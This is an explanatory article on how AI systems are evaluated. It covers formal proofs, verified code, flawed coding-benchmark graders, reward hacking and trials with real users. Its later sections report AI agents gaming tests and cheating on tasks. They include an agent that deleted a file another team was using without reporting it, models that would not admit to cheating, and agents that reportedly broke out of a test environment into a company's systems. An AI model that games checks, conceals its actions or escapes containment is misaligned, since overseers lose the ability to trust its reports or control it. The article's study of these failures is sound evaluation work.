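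People needed longer to understand the result than to check it. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that Impagliazzo found the first version OpenAI sent completely unreadable, so experts prepared a clearer one before publication. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes a further simplification a month later.

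### When the Lean code proves something else

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns that a paper described as "checked in Lean" may not have had its main theorem checked. About 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the post estimates that for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more.

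The Lean proof of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis covers a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but Szeider confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended result and is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

Even when the formal theorem matches the original claim, the formal proof may not match the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect argument for a true claim, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, and asked it to turn the argument into Lean code. The argument factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The model corrected the mistake without flagging the change and returned a valid proof. That proof is good evidence that the claim is true, but it is not evidence that the supplied argument was correct.

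Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For example, one estimate in the paper requires control of four additional derivatives, while the closest Lean version is weaker because it requires five. They do not say that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But the Lean check does not cover the paper's estimate, which matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse that estimate elsewhere.

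### Programs that come with proofs

The same method works for software. In verified code generation, a model writes a program, a formal specification of what the program must do, and a proof that the program meets the specification for every input. For the refund shop, the specification might be that a payment is never negative and never exceeds the price of the order.

But a program that always pays nothing would meet this specification. The manager could add that a customer who returns an undamaged item within 30 days gets the full price. That rules out the program but doesn't specify whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery. If the model picks the wrong start date, it can produce a valid proof for a program that follows the wrong policy.

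Verina, a benchmark that Zhe Ye and colleagues published in May 2025, therefore scores code, specifications and proofs separately on 189 programming tasks in Lean. A specification passes if it accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. In the first results, OpenAI's o4-mini, with one attempt at each, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks, good specifications for 51.0% and valid proofs for only 3.6%. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues built a larger benchmark, from September 2025, with 12,504 specifications for which models must write both the program and the proof, a task they call "vericoding". Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny's tools fill in much of the proof automatically, and Verus checks programs written in Rust.

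These figures are too old to show what current models can do. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one sign of progress, a checker for Lean proofs called con-leche. Claude, closely supervised by Breitner, wrote both the program and a proof that everything the program accepts is consistent, assuming that set theory is. Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel, so proving it correct in this sense did not make it slow. It was one of the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

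The correctness proof doesn't establish that con-leche is useful, because a checker that rejected every proof would never accept a false one. The developers still had to test it on real proofs. The correctness proof also covers only the program as written, but a computer runs a compiled version, and the compiler may have bugs. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the new version follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions to let a false proof through.

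### Proving what a neural network will do

Developers train a neural network instead of writing its rules, but the finished network is still a mathematical function, and it is sometimes possible to prove facts about it. Suppose a tiny network computes $y = 2a - b$ and answers "yes" if $y$ is positive. If $a$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $b$ between 0.4 and 0.6, then

$$2(0.9) - 0.6 = 1.2 \;\le\; y \;\le\; 2(1.1) - 0.4 = 1.8$$

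The answer is "yes" for every input in that range, including the infinitely many that nobody will test.

For larger networks, the method repeats this calculation layer by layer, and the limits can become too loose. Suppose the first layer computes $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = a - b$, and the second computes $z = h_1 - 2h_2$. The first layer's limits are 1.3 to 1.7 for $h_1$ and 0.3 to 0.7 for $h_2$, so the calculation gives limits of −0.1 to 1.1 for $z$, which don't establish whether $z$ is always positive. It is, because $z$ equals $3b - a$, which is never below 0.1. The calculated lower limit is too low because the method ignores that $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the same inputs, and so combines a small $a$ in $h_1$ with a large $a$ in $h_2$.

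One remedy is to divide the range of $a$ into four equal parts and repeat the calculation on each, which shows that $z$ is at least 0.05. This takes far more computation as the number of inputs grows, since dividing each of 20 inputs into four would give about a trillion combinations. Better tools track how each layer depends on the inputs and divide the problem only where necessary.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a related method on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 artificial neurons and five inputs. They proved that the networks had some of the desired properties and found inputs that violated others. They also showed that verifying such properties is NP-complete in general, so the time needed can grow extremely fast with network size.

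Researchers compare their verification tools each year in a competition called VNN-COMP, which had eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks in 2025. Many tasks involve proving that slight changes to a picture cannot change the label a network gives it. The benchmarks have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but the tools can prove only limited things about networks that large. A proof usually covers tiny changes to one photograph, and proofs for larger changes are much harder to find. Each photograph needs its own proof, so researchers commonly report another success rate, the share of test photographs for which they found one.

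Large language models are far bigger, and it is also hard to state formally what should be proved about them. It is easy to write a formula for "the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1%", but nobody knows how to write "the answer is honest" in terms of a network's inputs and outputs.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose extending such proofs to an AI system's effects on the world. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the chance of serious harm is below one in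 a million.

A small version would suit the refund shop. The world model would cover the payment system, the specification would cap total refunds at $5,000 a day, and a simple program would block any payment that would take the total over the cap. Nobody would have to verify the language model, because the guarantee would hold whatever its output.

The main objection is that the world is much harder to model than a payment system. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols, and that nobody can model people, biology or society accurately enough to carry a strong guarantee over to them. If the proof limits the chance of harm to $\varepsilon$ when the model is right, then

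$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + P(\text{the model is wrong})$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and there is a 5% chance that the model omits something important, the overall limit is just over 5%, and a stronger proof would barely lower it.

Supporters reply that a model can be useful without being exact. It can allow for a range of possibilities, so that the proof holds for all of them. Engineers can then monitor the system and switch to a simpler backup when events fall outside that range. These precautions make sense for a power grid or an aircraft, where engineers already have good models and know what a safe state looks like. They help less with an agent that talks to millions of people, because it is unclear which observations should trigger the backup or what the backup should do.

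A second objection is that nobody can specify harm in general. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is difficult and suggest starting with specifications for particular uses. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took a similar approach in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed.

The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely resolves the doubt, also raised by critics, that anyone could produce proofs of the necessary length. But mathematicians had agreed on how to state the hypothesis long before anyone proved it, and no one has a comparable statement of what it means for a general-purpose agent to be safe.

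## When an output passes the check but is not what the user wanted

Most of what people ask of AI systems is hard to state formally. A shop owner who asks for a faster checkout page wants code that works, breaks nothing else and makes sense to the next programmer, and nobody can write all of that as a formula. Testers therefore check something easier. For code, they usually use unit tests, which are short programs that each run one part of the code and compare the result with the expected one.

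### Two ways a grader can be wrong

A grader can pass work that the user would reject, or fail work that the user would accept. The refund shop's grader passes an agent that refunds the right amount but reveals another customer's address. It fails an agent that sends a new cup to a customer who asked for one, because it checks for a $12 refund.

Let $u$ be the share of attempts that the user would accept. Let $w$ be the share of unacceptable attempts that the grader passes, and $r$ the share of acceptable attempts that it fails. The success rate is then

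$$s = u(1-r) + (1-u)\,w$$

Suppose the shop's manager would accept 70 of 100 attempts. If the grader fails 10% of those and passes 20% of the other 30, it passes 63 + 6 = 69. The measured success rate of 69% is within one point of the true rate of 70%, although the grader has misjudged 13 attempts, failing 7 that the manager would accept and passing 6 that the manager would not.

A flawed grader can still rank agents correctly. If $w$ and $r$ are the same for two agents, the difference between their measured success rates is $(1-r-w)$ times the true difference. With the figures above, a true lead of 10 points would appear as a lead of 7. The ranking can be wrong when the grader passes a larger share of one agent's bad work than of the other's.

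### What maintainers would not merge

The best measurement of how often a grader passes unwanted work comes from a study published in March 2026 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, an agent receives a report of the problem and the project's code from before the original fix. The grader then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some failed before the original fix and should now pass, while others check that the rest of the program still works.

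METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project adopts, to review 296 changes written by AI. Two maintain scikit-learn, one Sphinx and one pytest, and these three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The changes came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change, though they may sometimes have guessed. It asked them to judge the changes as they normally would, but to overlook missing tests, since nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones.

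Maintainers do not always agree about what is good enough. To allow for this, METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged into their code. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would therefore score 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the grader's score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

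METR's margin of error leaves out uncertainty about the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 changes. The Wilson interval for 32 acceptances out of 47 runs from 54% to 80%. At those extremes, the adjusted gap would be about 15 or 29 points, so the gap is real, but its size is less certain than the published margin implies.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not solve the reported problem or contained bugs. Others solved it but broke something else, and others worked but were badly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to do what the report asked for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude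 models in that respect.

GPT-5's results show how such differences can upset a ranking. METR estimated how long a task could take a person before a model's chance of success fell to 50%:

| Model | Judged by the grader | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
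| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first by both the grader's verdicts and the maintainers'. GPT-5 ranks second by the grader's verdicts but ties for last by the maintainers'. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because few of the tasks are very short or very long, so the exact order in the right-hand column may be partly luck.

The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. The grader's score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the grader's score.

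The study shows that a score of 60% does not mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's real issues, but METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and a chance to revise. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the style problems. The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks they usually rely on, and the newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

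### Correct code that fails the tests

METR's main calculation assumed that the grader never fails good work. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes across 27 tasks and would have accepted a failed change on only one task. A larger audit suggests that the grader does fail some good work, in which case METR's gap is somewhat too wide.

OpenAI had helped to create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 tasks and keeping the 500 that seemed fair. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tests were to blame for the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task.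 They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the task did not mention. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", so any solution that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
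- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The auditors chose these tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the 500, not counting any among the tasks they did not audit. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, judged 14 of the 40 invalid, and extrapolated.

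OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination, which makes faulty tests harder to notice. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly mention, and the model's reasoning shows it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. A model that wrote an equally good fix without remembering the setting would have failed the tests.

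The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may also have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make its rivals' models look better than they are. That may be so, but OpenAI's own model was among those that could reproduce the fixes from memory, and anyone can look up the faulty tests.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Over eight months, leading models' success rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after auditing those tasks, as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken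 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, which could be too low because nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny.

Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro were too strict or enforced unstated requirements, as before. Other tasks had misleading descriptions, or tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. Models could still pass some of the broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be good work, and others may be incomplete fixes or lucky guesses at what the tests required.

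### Grading whether a project would accept the change

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to grade code as a project's maintainer would. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for the open-source projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They kept the instructions short, as they would for a colleague, and listed criteria for judging each solution. Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would reject any change that failed them. The rest cover qualities such as readability, which affect the score but would not necessarily stop a merge.

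Unit tests check whether the code works. A language model can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose, so that a good solution doesn't fail over a function's name. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there cannot detect the fault. Other checks look for changes to files the agent had no reason to touch. A language model judges style against written instructions.

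A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. A change that clears every blocker can still score less than 100%, so the share of such changes is at least as high as the average score.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, covers 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. Many of the criteria test thoroughness. If a user reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a parallel piece of code, for example, the agent should fix both. Scores dropped sharply from the previous version:

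| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

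The best and worst of these models were only 11 points apart on the older version, compared with 28 on the new one. A buyer who looked only at the old scores would have thought that Grok 4.7 was nearly as good as Claude Opus 5.5. Cognition makes the benchmark and also competes on it. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes SWE-2 with the model's score on FrontierCode 1.1, where it ranks third in the table above. SWE-2 drops to sixth on the new version, so there is little sign that Cognition designed the new tasks to favour it.

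Not every user needs code to meet a maintainer's standard. In one task from the first version, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for only the first line and printed the rest directly. The user would see exactly the same text, but the change failed a blocker because the lines of a warning might end up in different places if somebody later altered the function. That risk is a good reason for the maintainer of a large project to refuse the code, but not for someone who needs the program for an afternoon.

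### When the check becomes the target

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law, in its general form, is that a measure becomes less trustworthy when people make it a target. If a school teaches only what is in the exam, its results will improve more than its pupils' knowledge.

The same thing happens to a grader when developers use it to select or train a system. Suppose that on a hard task, 1% of a model's attempts are good and another 4% are worthless but still pass. If the model keeps trying until an attempt passes, it will almost certainly get a pass within 100 attempts, but four times out of five the result will be worthless. Repeated attempts are safe with Lean because its kernel almost never passes a false proof. In reinforcement learning, if every pass earns the same reward,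 the worthless attempts initially receive four times as much reinforcement as the good ones.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system satisfies the grader without doing the task. Most of the changes that METR's maintainers rejected were probably genuine but poor attempts rather than reward hacking. The CoinRun agent's mistake was also different, because the coin was a sound measure of success and the agent learned the wrong lesson from it. In reward hacking, the grader itself gives credit for the wrong behaviour.

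The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

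| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the two Claude models come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Faisal describes the percentages as shares of scenarios, but with 25 scenarios the lowest share above zero would be 4%. A model with a rate near 63% might cheat in every run of some scenarios and never in others, in which case a user could avoid the bad scenarios. It might instead cheat in about 63% of the runs of each scenario, and the user could not avoid the cheating that way.

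The differences are large enough to matter to a buyer, and Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. But the rates depend on the scenarios, so they do not show how often a model would cheat in a particular office. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a separate test by UK AISI, a British government institute, in which all five models cheated on some cybersecurity tasks and most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the language model it used to look for cheating may have missed some.

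Cheating can account for much of a success rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of attempts passed without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. Telling models not to cheat, and warning them that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the share of attempts with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the instructions tested. An earlier NIST audit found cheating in only 0.3% of the records it examined from the same benchmark, so the estimate depends heavily on the models and on how closely the auditors look.

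The consequences can also reach beyond the test. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test left a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also mentions Anthropic research in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

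### What better checking costs

Cognition and Gray Swan keep their tasks private to avoid contamination, but this also makes faults harder to find. Because SWE-bench Verified is public, OpenAI's critics can confirm that one of the tests required "get_annotation", while FrontierCode's users mostly have to trust Cognition's own quality checks.

Tests that the agent cannot see are fair only if it can work out what they require. Test writers can ensure this by stating every requirement in the instructions, as Terminal-Bench 4.0 does. The instructions for one of its tasks specify that a new version of a piece of software must be at least 5,000 times faster on a certain kind of input. Cognition objects that such detailed instructions leave out an important part of real work, inferring what the user wants from a brief request. Short instructions test this ability, but they also create a risk that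 the agent and the test writer will reasonably disagree about what the user wants.

Lists of criteria, or rubrics, allow for more than one good answer but take a long time to write. The 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode took 40 hours each, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Much of that time went on looking for mistakes in the grading. Each task's author tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then wrote a good one with a different design to check that it passed. Each author also wrote four solutions of varying quality to see whether the scores ranked them correctly. Even so, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that rubric design is subjective, since somebody has to decide which faults are serious enough to block a change. A language model that applies the rubric adds its own errors, as the grader in ShellBench did.

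Expert review comes closest to asking the user. OpenAI has trained reviewers grade GDPval, a test of professional work, and describes the approach as "resource-intensive". At ten minutes each, reviewing ShellBench's 84,600 attempts would take one person working full time about seven years. Experts also disagree. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers were more likely than the AI agents to call a task broken, and their judgements overlapped with the agents' categories only 74% of the time.

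A small amount of expert review can correct a cheap grader. Suppose the refund agent has a success rate of 80%, and the manager asks staff to examine 50 random passes and 50 random failures. They approve 45 of the passes and 10 of the failures. The share of attempts they would accept is then about

$$0.8 \times \frac{45}{50} + 0.2 \times \frac{10}{50} = 0.76$$

This takes 100 reviews, however many requests the grader has processed. The estimate is rough. If the staff approve 45 out of 50 passes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. They would also have to repeat the reviews after each update to the agent, since a new version may make more of the mistakes that the grader lets through.

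## Measuring results with real users

Researchers have to test an AI system with people to find out how it affects its users. Expert reviewers can judge whether a piece of work is good without knowing whether it helped the person who asked for it. For example, a chatbot may give excellent advice on any case a doctor describes but be of little use to patients, who may leave out a symptom, misread the reply or want something else.

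In 2006, Sean McNee, John Riedl and Joseph Konstan argued in *Being Accurate Is Not Enough* that accuracy scores had harmed recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, books or holidays. Testers usually hid some of a user's past ratings and checked how well the program predicted them. On this test, a travel site could score very well by recommending only places the customer had already visited.

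In *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), Kiri Wagstaff found that only one of 148 papers with experiments at a leading conference the year before interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for sorting irises, but not for deciding which mushrooms are safe to eat. Wagstaff wanted researchers to aim for results outside the laboratory, such as a life saved by a program's diagnosis.

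### A medical trial with 1,298 people

The best-known test of this kind appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. (Andrew Bean also led the 2025 review of construct validity in benchmarks.)

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. For each, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned each at random to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches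 and their own knowledge.

Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind that choice. Naming any condition on the doctors' list counted as a success. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one while chatting with a participant | Chose the best course of action when working alone |
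|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. They chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group.

According to the study's abstract, chatbot users did no better than the control group on either measure. In fact, they were clearly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If the chatbot users were right a third of the time, those odds would put the control group at about 47%. Choosing a chatbot over a search engine because of the 94.9% figure would therefore have been a mistake.

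### Where the right answers got lost

Much of the loss happened before the models gave any advice. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the first message left out important information in 16 of them. In seven of those 16, the participant supplied more symptoms later.

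Participants then failed to use many of the right answers they received. Fewer than 34.5% of their final answers contained a relevant condition, so at most about half of the people whose chatbot mentioned one could have included it. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were right. Participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the good suggestions, since 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were right.

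The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants lived in Britain.

A doctor would normally draw out the missing facts by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what patients experience and what they manage to put into words. It cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history alone matched their final one in 66 cases. A chatbot that asked the right questions might therefore recover much of what the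 participants left out, but an exam question that supplies all the facts cannot test whether a chatbot can do this.

Participants in the trial were acting out a written case, so they could not describe how the pain felt, and they had less reason to read the replies carefully than someone who was ill. Real patients might also be too frightened to think clearly. But these limitations applied to the control group as well, so they do not easily explain why the chatbot users did worse.

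### Simulated users

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user. When Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the best course of action in 57.3%, well above the results with real people.

The simulated patients also poorly predicted how real people's results would differ between scenarios. When simulated patients did 30 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real people typically did only 6 to 10 points better at choosing a course of action. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' results. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the best course of action in all ten attempts or in none.

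Tests of customer-service agents have similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on the 165 tasks of τ-bench. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote in similar styles and rarely showed frustration, so agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. The simulated customers also gave more favourable feedback.

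*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Tests with simulated users overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so they would be less useful to a shop with many such customers.

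The usual checks that developers could run before relying on a simulator are incomplete. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but all four existing sets of checks missed the bias.

The manager of the refund shop avoided most of these problems by testing the agent on real emails, which contain customers' omissions and confused wording. The success rate is a good guide as long as the agent settles each request from a single message. If the agent starts asking questions, old emails cannot show how customers will answer.

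### Whether newer models help people more

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are much more capable. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but did not know whether users would benefit. A larger trial in China compared DeepSeek with search engines. Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces trial registrations, lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025 for this trial, but no results.

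Other recent studies are encouraging but measure different things. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that newer models, including GPT-5.2, judged how urgent a case was more accurately from messages written in a patient's style than from exam-style questions. No patients or other members of the public took part, so the study does not show whether people would give the model the right facts or follow its advice.

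Google has tested a chatbot that takes medical histories with 98 real patients. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). By the rule of three, the true rate of safety stops could still be up to about 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients were better off than with an ordinary appointment.

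*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults help preparing for a doctor's appointment. Some were randomly assigned an ordinary chatbot with minimal instructions, and others one of two agents that took them through the preparation step by step. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians also rated the agents' conversations as more thorough, better suited to each patient and about as safe. This is good evidence that guiding the conversation helps, at least in people's own estimation. But the study had no group without a chatbot, and the survey came immediately after the conversation, before anyone could know whether the appointment had gone better.

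### When a person and an AI system work together

People can improve an AI system's results as well as worsen them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and teams of both. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the person was better than the AI system, the team did better than the person by 0.46. When the AI system was better, the team did worse than the AI system by 0.54.

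This is partly because people find it hard to tell when to overrule an AI system. In one cited experiment, radiologists who were normally right about 80% of the time were right only 20% to 45% of the time when a supposed AI system gave them wrong suggestions. Experienced radiologists were also misled, though less often.

Doctors seem to gain more from language models than the participants in Bean and colleagues' trial did. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. But doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

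When an AI system can complete a task by itself, such as reading a scan that the hospital already has, its success rate when tested alone is a reasonable guide to the results in practice. That rate is a much less reliable guide when only the user has the necessary information, such as their symptoms, or when the user has to act on the answer.

### Whether AI saves programmers time

Programmers are better placed than patients to judge an AI system's output, but they can still misjudge how much it helps them. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers list tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

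An earlier set of experiments found the opposite. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines trials at three companies, covering 4,867 developers, in which randomly chosen developers received a tool that suggests code as they type. Those given the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained the most, which may partly explain why the results differ from METR's, since METR had chosen experts working on familiar code.

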